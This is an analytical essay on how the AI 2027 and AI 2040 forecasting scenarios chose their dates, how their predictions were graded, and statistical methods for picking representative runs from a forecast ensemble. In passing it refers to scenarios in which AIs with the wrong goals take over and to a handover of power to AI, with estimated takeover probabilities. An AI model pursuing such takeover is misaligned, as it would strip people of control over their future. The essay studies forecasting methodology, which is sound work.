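During the project, Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028. He attributed the change mainly to the benchmark argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing. He also suspected that events such as a slowdown in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had made him receptive to it. The group considered making the story's events happen about a year later, but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of time and hardly changed the story's implications. They recorded the new median in a footnote.

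Scott Alexander announced the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that it "would be annoying to change". This was accurate, but it was a new justification, because the group had originally chosen the year as a median. Kokotajlo changed his forecast in response to the modelling but kept the story's dates.

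The participants disagree about which event the 2027 median was for. Kokotajlo described it as a median for AGI, and Alexander described it as a median for the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration that begins once AI does AI research. Lifland thought it was for AGI or perhaps superintelligence, then added that Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence might have been 2030. If so, the story's date for superintelligence, December 2027, was already years earlier than Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing.

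Lifland and Alexander also date the start of the project differently. Lifland wrote most of a first draft in early 2024, but Alexander put the start in that summer, around when Thomas Larsen, another co-author, joined. Accounts of the other authors' medians differ too. In April 2025, Alexander placed them in the later 2020s or early 2030s. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), an article published by a Japanese consultancy, reports that the website of the group's next scenario gave 2031 to 2035 for AGI. The two ranges may refer to different milestones.

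### What the models contributed

The group wrote the story and its five research supplements in parallel and revised each in the light of the other for months. Kokotajlo described the role of each supplement:

| Supplement | Role in the story |
|---|---|
| Compute | The group imported its figures directly, starting with a version from early 2024 |
| AI goals | Early versions led the group to choose the AIs' ultimate goals |
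| Security | It made China's theft of the leading AI look likely and informed decisions about cyberattacks |
| Takeoff | It supplied milestones and research speed-ups, and otherwise served mostly as a check |
| Timelines | It served mostly as a check on the year |

The pace of the takeoff has the least certain origin. A practice scenario, which the group mostly scrapped, used a simplified version of Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland couldn't remember how much their own takeoff model later changed the timing of the milestones, but they thought an early, crude version might have changed it significantly.

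One critic claimed that the models had not generated the story in any meaningful sense. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation built the website, compared the timelines model to a rough calculation that a writer does in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't completely crazy. Kokotajlo thought Habryka's description was closer to the truth but undersold the modelling. He wrote that the group would have rewritten the story if the timelines model had convinced them that 2027 was implausible.

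That commitment gave the timelines model a real role, but few dates fail a plausibility check when the forecast is wide. FutureSearch's model-based median for the SC was January 2032, but Schwarz still called 2027 "conceivable". A story set in 2032 would have passed the same check at least as easily. The check also wasn't fully independent, because a crude version of one of the models had helped to set the date that the finished version was used to test.

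Other scenario writers don't seem to have drawn their stories from ensembles either. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, began one scenario in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* by asking what would happen if AI progress stalled. It developed the set through several rounds of feedback and revision between August 2024 and April 2025. In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) followed an earlier set, also for 2030, that officials first developed in 2023. Keeping the same year after three years of rapid progress suggests that 2030 is a planning horizon rather than an estimate of when AI will reach a milestone.

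### Where the date fell in the forecasts

In AI 2027, the superhuman coder (SC) arrives in March 2027, five months before the median of Lifland's original time-horizon model. In the corrected model, about 30% of runs reached the SC by the end of 2027. If those arrivals were spread evenly from the model's start in April 2025, March 2027 would be at the 22nd percentile. The true figure is probably lower, because few runs are likely to reach the SC in the first months.

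In the tabletop exercise that the AI Futures Project runs for researchers and officials, players take over the story in April 2027, just after the SC arrives. The group's *About Us* page explains that this is the last point in the scenario that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Its reasons are that governments are unlikely to intervene strongly before a company automates research engineering, and that no company is likely to have good enough security by then to keep China out. Both claims concern the order of events and could be right even if the SC arrived in 2031, so a reader can accept that order while rejecting the 2027 date.

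### Reasons for and against picking by hand

A run from a takeoff model gives dates, computing power and research speeds, but no spies, elections or company boards, so even a writer who drew a run at random would have to invent most of the plot. Kokotajlo and colleagues used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to develop the plot of AI 2027.

Working out the plot can also expose problems that simulated capability curves wouldn't show. Lifland recalled that the group tried to write a hopeful ending in which companies slowed down for long enough to be confident that their AIs shared human goals. They couldn't find a version with believable international politics, so they settled for an ending in which a few months of delay happen to be enough.

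A co-author of AI 2027 defended the use of Kokotajlo's date by arguing that the story was meant to represent his view, and that giving one person the final say was better than design by committee. The same co-author later thought it would have been reasonable to push for a year between the authors' medians. But neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland had argued for a year halfway between their medians of 2028 and 2031, and a writer who used one would have no single set of beliefs from which to work out how fast the takeoff should be or how many chips the company should own.

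Some people would choose an early date even if they thought a later one more likely. One reader of the scenario objected that 2029 or 2030 was a more natural choice, and that the public would dismiss the warning if 2027 passed uneventfully. Another participant replied that it could be just as prudent to warn people about a serious risk that might arrive much sooner than they expect, even if the chance is below 50%. Lifland made a related point about speed in the AXRP interview, saying that slow takeoffs are plausible but feel less pressing because people can still act once they are under way.

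This is a good argument about what to prepare for, but it is hard to reconcile with AI 2027's front page, which states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy". A run chosen because it is dangerous is a stress test, like the storm that engineers design a bridge to withstand even though they don't expect it in any given year. Readers need to know whether the writer chose the run as a stress test, because that choice gives them no reason to think the date likely.

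There is little evidence that the group chose 2027 for drama. The co-author gave some weight to telling people that things could get strange very soon, but wasn't sure whether this had affected the decision and denied that publicity was an explicit consideration. Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging only after the year had been set. The best-documented influence is the effort that rewriting would have taken. Avoiding that effort can also bias a date. If the forecast moves later during a long project, a scenario with a fixed year becomes too fast, and its writers are least willing to change it when the draft is nearly finished.

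Publishing simulation code and percentiles beside a hand-picked story can also give the story too much authority, because readers may assume that the code produced it. Habryka thought that the supplements should ideally have opened with an explanation of their limited role. The group did describe on the website how it wrote the story, one period at a time, but Kokotajlo didn't explain which supplement had influenced what until after publication, in a discussion with critics.

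### A rule for acceptable dates

In another discussion, the same co-author suggested that using the modal year is fine as long as that year falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writer is transparent about the choice.

The range is wide enough to allow any coding date between 1.7 and 9.2 years in the toy ensemble, and 70% of runs pass by definition. AI 2027 passed easily under its original time-horizon model, but may be close to the lower limit under the corrected one.

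A date's percentile also changes after publication. By the time of the AXRP interview, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2030, and Lifland thought Kokotajlo still gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. In November 2026, the group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The year in the title went from the middle of Kokotajlo's forecast to near its early end, then part of the way back, while the story stayed the same. A writer who discloses a percentile should also give the date of the forecast it comes from.

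Takeoff length needs a test as well, and here the rule can mislead. Suppose a toy story puts the coding milestone at year 2, which is at the 19th percentile and passes. The writer then considers three takeoff lengths:

| Takeoff length | Percentile among all runs | Percentile among runs with the milestone at year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 11th | 19th |
| 12 months | 50th | 74th |
| 24 months | 76th | 94th |

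A story that has already fixed its coding date should be compared with runs that share that date. In those runs, the allowed range for takeoff is about 3 to 16 months, so the 3.5-month takeoff passes and the 24-month takeoff fails. Using all runs reverses both results, because the range becomes 4 months to almost 3 years. The ranges differ because early milestones tend to come with short takeoffs.

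Two choices that are each acceptable can also add up to an unacceptable total. If the coding date and the takeoff length are both at their 15th percentiles, superintelligence arrives after 2.1 years, at about the 12th percentile of arrival times. Only about 7% of runs have both a coding date at least that early and a takeoff at least that fast.

Astral Codex Ten described AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario" without specifying what the percentile measured. It could be the date, the takeoff length or some overall impression of speed. In the toy ensemble, if a story has an earlier date than 80% of runs and a shorter takeoff than 80% of runs, only about 10% of runs match or beat it on both.

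A writer can't reasonably apply the rule to every number in a story, because real histories contain some extreme values. About 54% of toy runs pass on both date and takeoff length, and with ten independent quantities, fewer than 3% would pass on all ten. It makes most sense to apply the rule to the one or two numbers readers are likely to remember, and to judge takeoff length against runs that share the story's date.

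### The two dates in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project chose the starting point of its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, in much the same way. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Thomas Larsen led the project and had the final say on its content. Hamamoto reports from the scenario's website that 2030 was roughly Larsen's median when work began, meaning he saw about even odds of things going that fast or faster. Likewise, 2027 had been roughly Kokotajlo's median. The group wanted its scenarios to cover the range of its uncertainty, but two people's medians leave out the late tail. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's own median for superintelligence was 2036.

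Hamamoto describes 2030 as the year when AI would fully automate AI research, while the group's announcement describes it as the year of superintelligence. Both can be true if takeoff is short. Lifland's median time from the automated coder (AC) to an AI capable of taking over the world was about one year in a race at nearly full speed.

The year 2040, by contrast, comes from a scenario that the group calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Five of its authors put the chance that governments carry out Plan A at 3% to 15%, and the chance of the race at 25% to 50%. Building the story around such an unlikely choice would be odd in a forecast, but it is reasonable in a recommendation, whose purpose is to make the choice more likely.

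A recommendation is better judged by what would happen if people followed it. Lifland estimated a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by AIs with the wrong goals if governments attempted Plan A from early 2029, compared with 25% for the race. He had little confidence in the exact figures but was confident that Plan A was substantially better.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander explained that America acts wisely "by narrative fiat" while its rivals still have to behave believably. In a Monte Carlo model, this amounts to setting American policy by hand and simulating the rest. Selecting runs in which a treaty happens to be signed could instead make the treaty look easier to reach than it is, because a disaster might already have frightened both governments in most of those runs.

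Speaking for himself, Alexander also gave reasons for limiting the delay to a decade or two. Arms-control deals tend to break down, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips might build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than ten years, and better technology would make secret projects easier. None of these reasons favors 2040 in particular. He wrote that the explosion of AI progress follows soon after 2040 "just for narrative flow", and that humanity should wait until 2100 if its AIs need that long to be sure of their safety. One critic complained that readers can't tell which parts of the scenario the authors want and which they included for realism, citing the handover of power to AI in 2040 as the main example.

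The 2030 baseline still has to meet a forecaster's standard, because the plan's schedule depends on it. In the story, the United States proposes the deal in 2029, a year before the baseline date. A toy policy that begins a year before the median coding date comes too late in 36% of runs. The real margin may be worse, because Kokotajlo's median for the AC in the August 2026 forecasts from Lifland and colleagues was November 2027, more than a year before the fictional negotiations begin.

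## How readers interpret and grade a single narrated run

Most people who read a scenario don't study the ensemble behind it. They judge the forecast by the story, first by whether it sounds plausible and later by whether its dates come true, and both tests can mislead them.

### Why detail persuades

Adding a detail to a prediction cannot make it more probable, because every history that fits the detailed version also fits the plain one. In the toy ensemble, superintelligence arrives within five years in 47% of runs. Only 35% of runs have a coding milestone within four years followed by a takeoff lasting less than a year. The longer description may still sound more likely, because it explains how superintelligence could come so soon.

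Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this error in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller.

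Experienced forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Each person saw only one of the questions, so they couldn't notice the contradiction.

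The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, and AI 2027 similarly gives its readers a reason to expect superintelligence, which is that automated coding speeds up research and the research produces better AI. A reader who had never considered this chain of events may be right to think superintelligence more likely after reading about it. But the same chain could begin in 2029 or 2032, and the story gives details for only one starting year.

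Philip Tetlock found a related effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had specialists work through detailed scenarios for the future of Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. The vivid detail made each possibility seem likelier, and the specialists' probabilities for all the outcomes added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts who drew on many ideas were usually the better forecasters, but they were more susceptible to this effect than experts who relied on one big theory.

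Readers also can't easily see how quickly a story's probability falls as it gets longer. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance, though no single step looks doubtful. Detail makes some readers more skeptical instead. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted the neuroscientist Gary Marcus, who compared AI 2027 with a Netflix thriller. A story's vividness is poor evidence for or against the forecast behind it.

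### How a modal year became a delayed prediction

Many readers took the year in AI 2027's title as a confident prediction. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to its front page explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. They described their medians as "somewhat longer" and linked those words to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms. The same month, Kokotajlo wrote on social media that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his forecast was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

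At the end of December, the group released its new model, and newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. The model forecasts AI capabilities, not human extinction, but eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) announced that a "Leading AI Doomsayer" had rethought "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

In its January 2026 clarification, the AI Futures Project identified three errors in the coverage:

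- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident that a milestone would arrive in 2027.
- Some compared the old modal year with a new median, or with the new model's run at median parameters.
- Some presented the model website's default display as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's parameters.

Comparing a mode with a median can create an apparent delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. In the toy ensemble, the modal coding date is 2.1 years and the median is 4 years. If a writer uses the mode and the forecaster later publishes the median, a reporter who compares the two will find an apparent delay of almost two years.

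The Independent's article shows how the errors combine. It reported "about a three-year delay" and gave 2034 as the revised date for superintelligence, at least six years later than in the story. It also quoted Kokotajlo's "around 2030" without explaining that the 2034 date came from a colleague's parameters.

The main table in the clarification has separate columns for the modal year, the median arrival date and the date from the all-median run. It also separates the forecasters' own views from the outputs of their models. Comparing medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the two dates shows that both forecasters really had moved later:

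| Forecaster | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |

The changes are calculated by treating a forecast for a year as the middle of that year, as the project did in its own graph. The newspapers therefore got the direction of the change right but its size wrong, and several misattributed the forecast.

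The AI Futures Project admitted that the comparison was "tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. It had noted in the top-left corner of the website that the default display used Lifland's parameters, but it switched the default to Kokotajlo's anyway. When a reader asked whether it had contacted the journalists, the project replied that it had written to each publication's general address. Only one publication had answered, and it denied any error.

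The original presentation also added to the confusion. The group had no time to graph the authors' overall views, so it mainly circulated a graph of one model's output, which was faster than Lifland's own forecast. Soon after publication, Max Harms predicted that people would look back on the story and think it was too fast, and he wished the authors had made that warning more visible. Lifland agreed that perhaps they should have, but thought stronger caveats might have made them less credible to readers unused to such warnings.

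### How the authors graded the story

In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with events. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, with 100% meaning that reality was on schedule and 50% that it was moving half as fast. Their overall grade was about 65%, and they judged most of the qualitative predictions on schedule.

The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. In the story, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%, so the gain was less than a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation was $500 billion in October 2025, while the story's leading company reached that level in June.

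The grade depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo combined these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged the results within each category before combining the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they were most uncertain about how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, and capabilities can be tracked directly. Their reason is sensible, but the 65% figure is still imprecise.

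The grade also depended on which curve counted as the prediction. Progress ran at 66% of the predicted pace when measured against the mistaken time-horizon graph that the authors had shared, but at 104% when measured against a central run of the original model that reached the superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027.

A low grade for research uplift reflects a wrong starting point as well as slow progress. The authors wrote the story before METR published its trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools. The AI Futures Project explained that the story's estimate of uplift in early 2025 was therefore too high. By late 2025, uplift had only reached about the level the authors had assumed for the start of the year.

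To turn pace into dates, divide the time between publication and an event in the story by the pace:

new date = April 2025 + (story date − April 2025) / pace

If coding automation comes at the start of 2027 and superintelligence at the end of that year, the formula gives:

| Pace | Coding automation | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
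| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

These dates agree with the authors' published conversions, which put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029 at a 65% pace. To allow for slower growth in computing power and labour, they then adjusted the AI Futures Model's parameters to reproduce the stretched dates without that slowdown, and switched the slowdown back on. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

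The formula lengthens the takeoff by the same factor as the wait before it, so a one-year takeoff becomes 18 months at a 65% pace. It effectively assumes that the date of the coding milestone and the length of the takeoff are perfectly correlated. Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that the adjusted takeoff of about two years was slower than Kokotajlo's median of about one year.

A July 2026 note raised the grade to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the change came from the choice of predictions, since they dropped the old benchmark and computing-power predictions for 2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and graded public and internal uplift separately. They also thought the story's account of mid-2026 was less accurate than its beginning, because China hadn't consolidated its AI projects as the story described.

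Kokotajlo used the 75% pace as evidence for his August forecast, moving his median for the automated coder (AC) one month earlier. The pace implied a date of mid-2027, and he was struck that this was close to the dates from three other methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. But the grading uses some of the same measurements as those methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent methods would be.

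### When a story should be too fast

A story from the early part of an ensemble will usually look too fast, even if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated. In the toy ensemble, a story with the coding milestone at year 2 is faster than 81% of runs. Measured by the date of that milestone, the median run moves at 50% of the story's pace, and the middle 80% of runs move at 18% to 143% of it. A final grade of 65% would mean the milestone arrived after 3.1 years, earlier than the ensemble's median.

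The same calculation can be applied to AI 2027, whose SC arrives 23 months after April 2025. For each forecast, the last column divides those 23 months by the number of months until the forecast's median:

| Forecast for the SC | Median | Expected pace |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's original time-horizon model | August 2027 | 82% |
| Kokotajlo's own forecast at publication | early 2028 | about 68% |
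| Lifland's original benchmark model | December 2028 | 52% |
| Lifland's corrected time-horizon model | November 2029 | 42% |
| Lifland's own forecast at publication | 2030 | about 37% |

If the first year's pace had continued, a grade of 65% would have meant progress close to what Kokotajlo expected and faster than Lifland's median forecast. A reader who treats the story as the forecast would see the same grade as a clear miss.

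The first year's pace may not predict the pace of later years, since steady and accelerating growth look much the same at first. The authors doubted that evidence available by the end of 2026 would settle whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that two people can predict the same benchmark scores but different dates for human-level AI, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real-world ability. Scores that match both predictions can't settle that disagreement. But people in its survey who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so the results provide some evidence about timelines.

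### Scoring the ensemble instead

Measurements can test every run, not just the one in the story. The usual method gives more weight to runs that fit the evidence:

1. Choose a quantity that every run simulates and that researchers can measure, such as the time horizon on a certain date.
2. Give each run the weight exp(−(y − m)² / 2s²), where y is the logarithm of the measured value, m is the logarithm of the run's value and s is the measurement error on the logarithmic scale.
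3. Recalculate the forecast. The new probability of a milestone by a given year is the total weight of the runs that reach it by then, divided by the total weight of all runs.
4. To compare the ensemble with a rival, calculate the average weight in each, using the same measurements and errors. The ensemble with the higher average predicted the evidence better.

Suppose the toy coding date is again the number of doublings (median 16) times the doubling time (median 3 months). Researchers then measure a doubling time of 4 months, with a log error of 0.35. Reweighting the runs by this measurement moves the median coding date from 4 years to about 5, and the share of runs that reach the milestone by year 2 falls from 19% to about 3%.

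A typical run selected to reach the milestone at year 2 needs 13.5 doublings of 1.8 months each. If readers grade it as a story, its pace is therefore about 45%, and stretching it moves the milestone to about 4.5 years. That is half a year earlier than the reweighted median, because stretching corrects the doubling time but keeps the run's unusually low number of doublings.

Scoring a single measurement can also discredit an overconfident reading of the story without showing which of two cautious forecasts is better. A forecaster who was sure that the doubling time was 1.8 months, give or take 10%, would have given the 4-month measurement about a fifth of the probability that the ensemble did. But the measurement barely distinguishes the ensemble from a rival forecast with a median doubling time of 6 months and the same spread.

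The AI Futures Project has used both filtering and reweighting. Its filter for runs with a 1.7x speed-up amounted to an extreme form of reweighting, since every run that failed to match got a weight of zero. For the August forecasts, Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident that the AC would arrive by 2035, so he reweighted its runs to match his own distribution of AC dates. This preserves the link between early AC dates and fast takeoffs, but it can't test the model, because the weights come from his judgment rather than from data.

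Scoring has practical limits too. The simulations behind AI 2027's timelines forecast produced time horizons but not company valuations, so they can't be scored on everything the story predicted. A modeller who has already used a measurement to set the parameters shouldn't use it again to weight the runs, because that counts the same evidence twice. Related measurements, such as several estimates of computing power, shouldn't be treated as independent. If every run uses the same wrong equation, reweighting can favour the least inaccurate runs but can't correct the equation.

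### What would count as a failure?

Some critics think AI 2027's authors judge the forecast by standards too flexible for it to fail, because they look prescient if events match the story and can point to their slower median forecasts if progress is slower. One commenter called evaluating AI 2027 "annoying" because its authors kept explaining that they had expected slower progress.

Lifland replied that checking the story was still useful, because it showed how events compared with the authors' best guess for a world with those timelines. The authors had recorded their longer medians when they published the story, so they didn't invent them after a prediction failed. On the front page, they argue that concrete predictions "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right".

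This defends the dates well, but the looser predictions less well. The story's leading company was three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In their review of 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real lead at zero to two months without naming the leader, and a reader asked how they could grade the prediction without doing so. In August, their largest error concerned public attention to AI, which they had tied to a particular survey. They wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. That may be true, but replacing a measure after it gives a bad result makes the next grade harder to trust.

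Another critic argued that the timelines model had so many hand-chosen parameters that its authors might as well have drawn the graph themselves. Lifland conceded that he had probably tuned them somewhat towards his existing beliefs, and that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the model. But he pointed out that the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's views, which it couldn't have done if they had simply fitted it to their opinions.

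Even a clear outcome would be limited evidence about whose forecast was better. Suppose one forecaster gave the SC a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, roughly Kokotajlo's view at publication, and another gave it 20%. If it doesn't arrive by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 0.8 to 0.5, or 1.6 to 1, and if it does, the evidence favours the first by 2.5 to 1.

The forecast's conditions need to be equally clear. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns. Their supplementary material implied that the forecasts did, but some forecasters had assumed the opposite. The August forecasts assume no such slowdowns. If a government restricts AI and a milestone then arrives late, graders will have to estimate when it would have arrived without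 the restriction.

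## Choosing and labelling a small set of runs

AI 2027 has two endings, but they split only after AI has automated coding, so both have the same date for that milestone. A writer who wants to show some of the uncertainty about dates and speeds needs several runs, chosen as a set.

### Drawing at random

The easiest method is to draw a few runs at random. Each run has its own date and takeoff length, so the writer doesn't have to work out how the two are related. But a small random set can misrepresent the ensemble. In the toy ensemble, 19% of runs reach the coding milestone by year 2, yet about a third of random sets of five contain no such run. In about one set in ten, the correlation is reversed, with earlier milestones followed by longer takeoffs.

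If you sort the ensemble by coding date, split it into five equal groups and draw one run from each, the five runs will cover a range of coding dates, but their takeoff lengths may all be similar.

### Fixed percentiles of one milestone

A writer can leave less to chance by choosing runs at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the coding date. In the toy ensemble, these are 1.4, 4 and 11.2 years. Each run also needs a takeoff length, and there are at least three ways to assign one:

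| Coding milestone | Median takeoff for that date | Same takeoff for every run | Same percentile as the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years (10th percentile) | 5.6 months | 12 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 years (50th) | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 11.2 years (90th) | 26 months | 12 months | 43 months |

Giving every run a one-year takeoff erases the correlation between when the milestone arrives and how long the takeoff lasts. One year is the median across the whole ensemble, but 83% of takeoffs are shorter than that when the milestone arrives at 1.4 years, and 83% are longer when it arrives at 11.2 years.

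Matching the percentiles of the two quantities exaggerates their correlation instead. Only about 4% of runs fall in the lowest tenth for both quantities, so a story with a 3.3-month takeoff is much more extreme than its "10th percentile" label suggests.

Giving each run the median takeoff length for its date, using the formula for conditional takeoff length, produces the right trend. The three runs also need weights if readers are to treat them as a miniature forecast. Swanson's rule, which oil companies use to summarise uncertain reserves, weights the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles at 30%, 40% and 30%. In the toy ensemble, these weights reproduce the spread of log coding dates almost exactly. But the three runs keep only about 35% of the variance in log takeoff length, and because each date has a single takeoff length, the correlation between date and takeoff length rises from 0.6 to 1.

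Giving each date both a faster and a slower takeoff restores the missing variation. For each date, the table uses the 16th and 84th percentiles of takeoff length, which are one standard deviation from the median on the logarithmic scale.

| Coding milestone | Faster takeoff | Slower takeoff | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 years | 2.5 months | 12 months | 15% |
| 4 years | 5.4 months | 27 months | 20% |
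| 11.2 years | 12 months | 58 months | 15% |

On a logarithmic scale, these six weighted runs have almost the same spreads and correlation as the full ensemble. They give a 50% chance of superintelligence within five years, compared with 47% for the ensemble. A writer could narrate two or three of them in full and summarise the others in a paragraph each.

The method becomes unwieldy when more than two quantities matter. Splitting the six runs again by the supply of computing power would make twelve.

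### One real run per cluster

Clustering sorts the runs into groups by overall similarity, so the writer doesn't have to divide every quantity separately. K-medoids clustering represents each of k groups by its medoid, the run with the smallest total distance to the other runs in the group. The better-known k-means method represents a group by its average, which may be a history the model never produced.

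The usual algorithm, partitioning around medoids, has two stages, which the online textbook section *K-Medoids* calls BUILD and SWAP. A scenario writer could use it as follows:

1. Define the distance between any two runs.
2. Choose k runs as starting medoids (BUILD) and assign every other run to the nearest one.
3. Exchange a medoid for another run whenever this lowers the total distance, and stop when no exchange helps (SWAP).
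4. Weight each medoid by the share of runs in its group.

The five invented runs used earlier to compare medians are few enough to cluster by hand. Let the distance between two runs be the difference between their coding dates plus the difference between their superintelligence dates.

| Run | Coding milestone | Superintelligence | Takeoff length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |
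| B | Year 3 | Year 7 | 4 years |
| C | Year 4 | Year 10 | 6 years |
| D | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| E | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 year |

B is the best single representative, with a total distance of 19 years to the other four. The best three are A, B and E, which reduce the total to 7 years. C and D are both nearest to B, so B gets a weight of 60%, and A and E get 20% each.

This set covers the dates well but underweights one-year takeoffs. Three of the five runs have a one-year takeoff, but such runs get only 40% of the weight because B, which has a four-year takeoff, now represents D. A writer who cares about takeoff length should include it in the distance measure, then compare the weighted set with the ensemble.

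The choice of scale can matter even more. If the writer wants only two runs, the best pair is B and E when distance is measured in years, but A and C when it is measured in logarithms of years. Measuring in years puts the late run E far from the others, while logarithms reduce that gap and give more weight to A's early dates. The writer should choose a distance before seeing which runs it selects.

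Runs that never reach a milestone have no date to compare, so the simplest solution is to put them in a separate group with its own weight and story.

If an ensemble splits into a fast group and a slow group, clustering with k set to 2 would normally pick one run from each, but band depth may pick a rare run between the two groups.

### Scenario reduction

Engineers planning for an uncertain future have a similar problem. A power company might simulate thousands of possible weeks of electricity demand, but calculating the best plan for all of them at once can take too long. *Scenario reduction in stochastic programming* (Dupačová, Gröwe-Kuska and Römisch, 2003) shows how to replace the full set with a small, weighted subset that leads to nearly the same decisions.

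They measured how far the subset is from the full set by imagining that the probability of each deleted scenario has to move to one that remains. The cost is the probability moved times the distance it travels. If p(i) is the probability of scenario i and c(i, j) is its distance from scenario j, the lowest possible cost is:

D = sum over deleted scenarios i of p(i) × [smallest c(i, j) over the kept scenarios j]

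The best weight for each kept scenario is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the deleted scenarios that are closer to it than to any other kept scenario. This rule gave B its 60% in the five-run example.

Finding the best subset is harder. Römisch, in *Scenario Reduction Techniques in Stochastic Programming*, classifies it as an "n-median" problem, the type that k-medoids also tries to solve. When all runs are equally likely and the distance is the same, the two methods are looking for the same set. Exact solutions are slow for large ensembles, so Dupačová and her co-authors proposed two shortcuts:

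- Forward selection starts with the best single scenario, then repeatedly adds the one that reduces D the most.
- Backward reduction starts with all the scenarios and repeatedly deletes the one whose removal increases D the least.

Forward selection picks B, then E, then A from the five runs, and so finds the best set of three. Backward reduction begins with a tie between deleting B and deleting D, which are only three years apart. If it deletes B and then C, it ends with A, D and E, whose total distance is 8 years instead of 7. It can't restore B, but a k-medoids swap that replaces D with B would produce the best set. Römisch recommends forward selection when keeping at most a quarter of the scenarios. Choosing a handful of stories from thousands of runs always meets that condition.

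Dupačová and colleagues tested their methods on 729 equally likely scenarios for a week of electricity demand, built from six successive days of low, medium or high demand. They compared the distance that remained after each reduction with the distance left by the best single scenario. Forward selection gave these results:

| Scenarios kept | Remaining distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 82% |
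| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 50 | 32% |

Going from one scenario to three removed over a third of the distance, but adding two more removed only another six percentage points. The exact figures are for electricity demand and would differ for a takeoff ensemble. Even a well-chosen set of five may leave out much of the ensemble, and a writer can calculate how much before deciding whether a sixth story is worth the work.

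The manual for GAMS, an optimisation package, says that scenario reduction makes no assumptions about how the uncertain quantities are correlated. A takeoff modeller doesn't need to specify how early milestones relate to short takeoffs, because each run already contains a milestone date and a takeoff speed. But a subset of only a few runs can show a different correlation from the full ensemble.

The method was designed for decisions, which suggests that the distance should reflect what readers will decide. If they will use the stories to decide how soon to prepare, a difference between two and four years matters more than one between 20 and 22, so measuring distance in the logarithm of years makes more sense than measuring it in years.

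### How climate scientists choose

Climate researchers have long used a few scenarios to represent many more simulations. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five stories about how society might develop this century, ranging from sustainable growth to heavy use of fossil fuels. Six modelling teams turned the stories into figures for energy, land use and emissions. For each story, the researchers named one team's version the "marker" scenario and kept the others to show how much the results depend on the model. Keywan Riahi and colleagues explained in 2017 that they chose markers partly for how well the model could represent the story, and that a marker isn't meant to be the median version.

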